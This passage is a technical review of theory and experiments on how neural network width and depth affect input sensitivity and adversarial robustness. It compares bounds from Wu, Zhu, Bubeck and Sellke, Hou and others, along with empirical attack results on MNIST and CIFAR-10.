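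Large language models may behave differently, because developers usually train them on far too much text for them to fit it all. That would put them below the threshold, where sensitivity rose with width in the image experiments. This comparison is speculative, because the image networks below the threshold were tiny and saw the same examples hundreds of times.

More recent work on language models addresses narrower questions. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2. Measured values reached 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3, a newer language model. These values describe only how sensitive this step is to its own input, not how strongly the scores depend on the text or what later layers do with the result. Newhouse and colleagues studied whole transformers, but they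 imposed limits on sensitivity and did not measure how it changes with size in ordinary models.

None of these studies compares trained input sensitivity across widths under µP, or across depths under Depth-µP or CompleteP, so they don't test the link between Yang's limits and measured input sensitivity. Khromov and Singh used the same learning rate at every width within each experiment. Under SP, a fixed learning rate has a stronger effect in a wider network, so their width trends reflect both the network's size and more aggressive training steps.

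Yang's limits suggest that in a cleaner experiment, sensitivity after a fixed number of training steps might level off with width instead of continuing to rise or fall. If µP networks approach a single limiting function as they widen, their Jacobians at a given input should converge too. Under Depth-µP, sensitivity should also level off with depth, whereas it grew steeply in the plain networks on MNIST1D. Training each network until it fits the data would be a harder test, because the limits hold the number of steps fixed while the network grows.

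## Do width and depth make a network more or less robust in theory?

A network is robust if its output barely changes when its input changes slightly. Some theorems imply that widening a network makes it less robust, others imply the opposite, and one predicts that robustness gets worse and then better. Most of these results are compatible, because some are upper bounds on sensitivity and others are lower bounds, and because much of the predicted effect of width and depth comes from the size of the initial weights.

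### Upper bounds that grow with width

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied adversarial training, in which the network minimises

loss on the original image + λ × (increase in loss when an attacker alters the image).

The constant λ sets how much weight robustness gets. A network classifies an image robustly if its answer is right and no small alteration changes that answer. Wu and colleagues measured these two conditions separately. They call the share of images that meet the second one, whether or not the answer is right, perturbation stability. These are their results for 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10:

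| Width | λ | Right on original images | Answer unchanged by attack | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5× | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10× | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1× | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5× | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10× | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, the attack changed slightly more of the wider networks' answers. With the best λ for each width, about 72 per cent of answers stayed the same under attack regardless of width, and the wider networks were more accurate. The best λ therefore does not transfer from a small network to a large one. But the ratio between the two parts of the loss roughly does, and Wu and colleagues used it to set λ automatically. For the widest network, this took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192 and worked just as well.

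Their theory concerns plain ReLU networks whose weights stay within a distance of order 1/√n of their starting values, where n is the width. With L hidden layers, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is then at most of order √(nL), even at the worst input near a given example. They also tracked the largest gradients the attack found during training, which were larger in wider networks. This supports the direction of the effect at a fixed λ but does not test the √n rate.

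Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, reached a gloomier conclusion, that width and depth both hurt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, converted their bound to a common measure and obtained

2^((3L−5)/2) √n.

Each extra layer multiplies the bound by 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8, the spectral norm of a wide square matrix at He initialisation. The bound therefore grows with depth as fast as the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is a very loose bound.

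The factor of √n in both bounds also looks like an overestimate, and an upper bound can rise with width even when the sensitivity stays flat or falls. In the initialisation that Zhu and colleagues use for this comparison, a network with one output has output weights of typical size 1, so the vector of n output weights has length √n. A proof that multiplies norms keeps this whole factor, as if the output weights lined up perfectly with the layers below, which they don't in a random network. With weights scaled in the same way, Dirksen and colleagues found that the gradient at a typical input has length of order √d in a very wide network, where d is the number of inputs, and this does not grow with width.

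### A lower bound that falls with size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, bounded sensitivity from the other side. Suppose a network with p parameters fits N training examples whose labels contain noise, and fits them more closely than the noise should allow. Its Lipschitz constant C must then satisfy, up to constants and logarithms,

C ≥ √(Nd/p).

The inputs here have length about 1, the labels are of order one, and the depth is fixed. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means they spread out over their d dimensions so that any smooth function is nearly constant across most inputs.

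The argument compares how hard it is to fit noise with how many functions a network can represent:

1. On most inputs, a function with Lipschitz constant C differs from its average by only about C/√d.
2. Such small variations rarely match random noise at N points. For a function chosen before seeing the labels, the probability is at most about e^(−Nd/C²).
3. A network with p parameters can represent only about e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about Nd/C².

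CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so Nd is about 150 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 50,000 parameters has just enough to fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least 55. This lower bound falls to 10 with 1.5 million parameters and to 1 with 150 million. Real images do not fill their dimensions evenly, so the effective d is probably much smaller, as is the number of parameters needed.

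Under the law, size is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit. A huge network can still be very sensitive, and the law does not establish that training will find a smooth function. It therefore does not conflict with the upper bounds of Wu and Huang. The law also does not apply if the labels contain no noise or the network does not fit the noise.

### Average sensitivity

Instead of the worst case, Zhu and colleagues consider a random change δ, drawn uniformly from all changes of length at most ε, and define perturbation stability as

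P = average of |J(x)δ|,

where J(x) is the Jacobian. The average runs over inputs, changes and initial weights. Despite its name, a larger P means a less robust network, so this is close to the reverse of the quantity that Wu and colleagues call perturbation stability.

A change chosen by an attacker can do much more damage than a random one. For a network with one output, a random change to the input moves the output about 0.8/√d times as far as the most damaging change of the same length. For an MNIST image, where d is 784 pixels, that is about 3 per cent. This factor does not depend on the network's size, so P can still show how sensitivity to an attack at a typical input varies with width and depth, but not whether a few inputs are unusually sensitive.

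Their main theorem bounds P/ε for plain ReLU networks after lazy training. Here L counts the weight matrices, k is the number of outputs, and constant factors are left out:

| Initialisation | Variance of input, hidden and output weights | Bound on P/ε |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/d, 1/n, 1/n | (√(L³n/d) e^(−n/L³) + √(k/d)) × (√2/2)^(L−2) |
| He | 2/d, 2/n, 2/n | √(L³n/d) e^(−n/L³) + √(k/d) |
| NTK-type | 2/n, 2/n, 1/k | √(L³n/k) e^(−n/L³) + 1 |

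In each row, the term without an exponential is the average sensitivity of the random network. The term with e^(−n/L³) is an allowance for how far training might move the Jacobian. As width grows, the √n in this allowance raises the bound until the exponential takes over and pushes it down, and after that the bound is constant. The peak is at n = L³/2. For ten layers, one output and NTK-type initialisation, with all constants set to 1, the three bounds compare as follows:

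| Width | Huang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58,000 | 32 | 287 |
| 500 | 130,000 | 71 | 430 |
| 1,000 | 180,000 | 100 | 369 |
| 10,000 | 580,000 | 316 | 1.1 |

The proof of Wu and colleagues' bound requires n/(ln n)⁶ to be at least L¹², which for ten layers means a width of about 10²². It therefore doesn't cover the small widths at which the bound looks better.

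The rising part of the bound from Zhu and colleagues is also doubtful. Their proof borrows lemmas that require a width of at least dL³, ignoring constants, and the bound peaks far below that, at L³/2. The theorem therefore gives good support for sensitivity levelling off in very wide networks, but little for the claim that width hurts robustness at first.

### Depth and the initial weights

The effect of depth depends almost entirely on the size of the hidden weights. Each hidden layer contributes a factor of √χ, where χ is the growth factor for squared changes in a random network. He and NTK-type initialisation have χ = 1, so the depth L matters only through the allowance for training. That allowance grows like L^1.5 once L³ exceeds the width, which is why Zhu and colleagues say depth hurts robustness polynomially. At width 10,000, the NTK-type bound is 1 for five layers, 1.1 for ten and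 about 2,600 for twenty.

LeCun initialisation has χ = 1/2, so the bound shrinks exponentially with depth. With 20 layers, the depth factor is (√2/2)^18 ≈ 0.002, so the network is about 500 times less sensitive than the bound for He initialisation allows.

This robustness mostly reflects a smaller output, because the network's output shrinks by the same factor. A small change in the input that moves the output by 1 per cent under He initialisation also moves it by 1 per cent under LeCun initialisation. To fit the labels, training has to enlarge the output by a factor of about 500, which enlarges the Jacobian too. This requires the weights to move much further, so at any given width a deep LeCun network is also further from the lazy training that the theorem assumes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are hard to train and describe a trade-off between robustness and trainability.

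Initial weights can create an apparent effect of width in the same way. In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) estimated that the Lipschitz constant of a random network falls as its width n grows, like 1/√n once n is well above the number of inputs. They used Xavier initialisation, which sets a layer's weight variance in proportion to 1/(inputs + outputs). Widening the first hidden layer therefore shrinks the input weights even though the number of inputs is unchanged, and this shrinks both the network's output and its sensitivity. With He initialisation, typical sensitivity does not depend on width. Abuduweili and Liu also found that depth raises sensitivity if the initial weights are large enough. Their formula uses the wrong average for ReLU's slope (1/4 instead of 1/2), so its constants are unreliable, but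 the directions of the width and depth effects are correct.

### Trained networks in Zhu and colleagues' experiments

Zhu and colleagues trained plain networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384 on MNIST, then measured P. With He initialisation, P rose and then fell as width increased at every depth, and it was larger in deeper networks. With LeCun initialisation, P was smaller in deeper networks. P differed more between depths in convolutional networks, and in residual networks it rose and fell only slightly with width.

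These trends match the predictions, but the peak may have a different cause. For two layers, the formula puts the peak at a width of 4. The narrowest network in the experiment had a width of 16, so by the formula P should only have fallen as width grew, but it rose at first. The formula also does not include the number of training examples. At a width of about 76, a two-layer network has as many weights as MNIST has training images, so the peak may be the one that Khromov and Singh measured near the interpolation threshold rather than the one in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

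### Why the proofs assume lazy training

To bound a trained network's Jacobian, one has to know something about its weights. At initialisation they are independent random numbers, so one can calculate how a product of weight matrices behaves. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so that calculation no longer applies. In lazy training, however, the weights stay so close to their starting values that few ReLU units switch on or off for a given input. One can then analyse the random network and add a correction for the small change in the weights.

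These theorems are therefore mostly about random networks. They do not cover networks trained under µP, where the closest result is the width-independent bound that follows from the spectral condition.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to go beyond lazy training. They proved that very small initial weights, such as weights of size 1/n² in a network much wider than L², force every weight matrix to move by many times its initial size. For two-layer networks with initial weights of size n^(−c), where c is at least 1.5, they then bounded P during the early part of training. If the width is much larger than the square of the number of examples, the bound falls like n^(−(c−1/2)). With c = 2 this is n^(−3/2), so doubling the width cuts the bound by a factor of about 2.8. (The paper gives n^(−5/2), which comes from the smaller of two terms in its formula.)

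However, this theorem covers only a period in which the network has learned almost nothing. The proof bounds sensitivity by a sum over all hidden units of the size of each unit's output weight times the length of its input weight vector. For inputs of length 1, the same sum also bounds the size of the output. So whenever the theorem guarantees a tiny sensitivity, the network is robust because its outputs are still close to zero, however large the labels are.

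The experiment is more informative. After 50 passes through MNIST, two-layer networks that started with these tiny weights had a much lower P than networks with He initialisation, and P fell steadily as width increased. Shrinking the initial weights further made less difference than the theorem predicts, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that their bound may not be tight.

### Early stopping in the kernel regime

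Lazy training does not settle whether a network is robust, because it also matters how long training lasts. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analysed networks so wide that they train like a fixed kernel method. (This is Yuhong Yang, not Greg Yang.) The network has to learn a function f\* from N noisy examples, and an attacker can move any test input by a distance of up to r. The adversarial risk is the average over test inputs x of

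the largest value of (f(x′) − f\*(x))² over all x′ within r of x.

If f\* has smoothness s of at least 1, where s is roughly its number of derivatives, no method can guarantee a risk below the order of

r² + N^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The r² term is unavoidable because f\* itself can change by order r between x and x′. The other term is the usual error from learning with limited data. Hou and colleagues proved that a wide network achieves this rate if s is greater than d/2 and training stops at a time of order N^((d+1)/(2s+d)).

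If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the risk is instead at least of order ln(N r^d), where N r^d is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. The network reproduces the noise in each of these examples' labels, so the attacker can move the input to the example with the largest error. With two input dimensions, a million examples and r = 0.01, about 300 examples are within reach, and the largest error among them is typically nearly three standard deviations of the noise.

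The two stopping times are far apart. With 1,000 examples, five input dimensions and s = 3, and leaving out constants, the best time is about 43, while the proof of poor robustness applies after about 4 million. In numerical tests on artificial data and on medical data from diabetes patients, the adversarial risk fell and then rose during training. A real network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, learned a function with sharp spikes at the noisy examples.

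A model with low ordinary test error can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Hou and colleagues considered a kernel with a narrow spike added, which earlier researchers had designed so that a perfect fit to noisy data would still have average error approaching zero as N grows. The fit's adversarial risk grows without limit, because an attacker can search for the spikes that an ordinary test input almost always misses.

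These networks have practically unlimited parameters, so the law of Bubeck and Sellke does not limit how smooth they can be. Yet a perfect fit makes them fragile when, as in the analysis by Hou and colleagues, the input dimension stays fixed while the number of examples grows. Neighbouring examples with different noise then end up close together, and any function that fits them must be steep. In high dimensions, random points on a unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, which leaves room for a function to fit noisy labels without changing steeply. With hundreds of input dimensions, N r^d is usually far below 1, and the lower bound from Hou and colleagues is too weak to be useful. They leave both high dimensions and feature learning as open questions.

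### The assumptions side by side

In this table, "lazy" includes the kernel regime:

| Result | Sensitivity measure | Initialisation | Training | Greater width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Worst gradient near an example (upper bound) | Random, wide-network scaling | Lazy, adversarial | Bound rises like √n | Bound rises like √L |
| Huang and colleagues, as converted by Zhu and colleagues | Average change (upper bound) | NTK-type | Lazy | Bound rises like √n | Bound rises exponentially |
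| Zhu and colleagues | Average change (upper bound) | LeCun | Lazy | Bound rises, falls, then levels off | Bound falls exponentially |
| Zhu and colleagues | Average change (upper bound) | He or NTK-type | Lazy | Bound rises, falls, then levels off | Bound rises polynomially |
| Zhu and colleagues, two layers | Average change (upper bound) | Very small weights | Not lazy, early steps only | Bound falls | Not covered |
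| Bubeck and Sellke | Lipschitz constant (lower bound) | Any | Any that fits noisy labels | Bound falls as parameters are added | No separate effect at fixed depth |
| Abuduweili and Liu | Lipschitz constant (estimate) | Xavier | None | Falls, like 1/√n at large widths | Rises if weights are large enough |
| Hou and colleagues | Worst error within distance r | NTK-type | Lazy | Very large width assumed; stopping time decides | Fixed |

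None of these results establishes whether the sensitivity of a fully trained, feature-learning network rises or falls with width. Evidence on that question has to come from experiments.

### Attacks on wider and deeper networks

Experiments can mislead too, because a failed attack makes a network look robust. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the conflicting literature and suspected that failed attacks might explain the disagreement. They trained plain and convolutional networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths, without adversarial training. They then attacked 1,000 test images with a standard gradient-based method and with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and ran automated checks for known ways attacks fail.

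The checks found no failures, and wider networks made fewer errors under attack in all three families. Errors under attack kept falling at widths where accuracy on the original images had almost stopped improving. For the plain and residual networks, a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant fell as robustness improved. The product of the layers' norms did not fall meaningfully. Gupta and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on separate validation images. This is a form of early stopping, so their result does not show that wide networks remain robust when they fit their training data completely.

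Together with the retuned networks of Wu and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that width helps image classifiers in practice, with or without adversarial training. The evidence that depth hurts is weaker. Abuduweili and Liu trained plain networks on MNIST and calculated the share of test images for which they could prove that no change of length up to 1 would alter a correct answer:

| Layers | Width | Accuracy | Provably robust | Lipschitz constant |
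|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 94.2% | 86.4% | 76.0 |
| 2 | 512 | 94.4% | 87.1% | 68.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 96.5% | 58.2% | 102.5 |
| 4 | 512 | 97.1% | 59.3% | 94.5 |

Quadrupling the width lowered the Lipschitz constant by 8 or 9 per cent, less than the roughly 14 per cent that their formula for random networks predicts at these widths. Doubling the depth raised it by more than a third. The large drop in provable robustness exaggerates the effect of depth, because the proof method tracks ranges of possible values through the network, and these ranges become looser with every layer.
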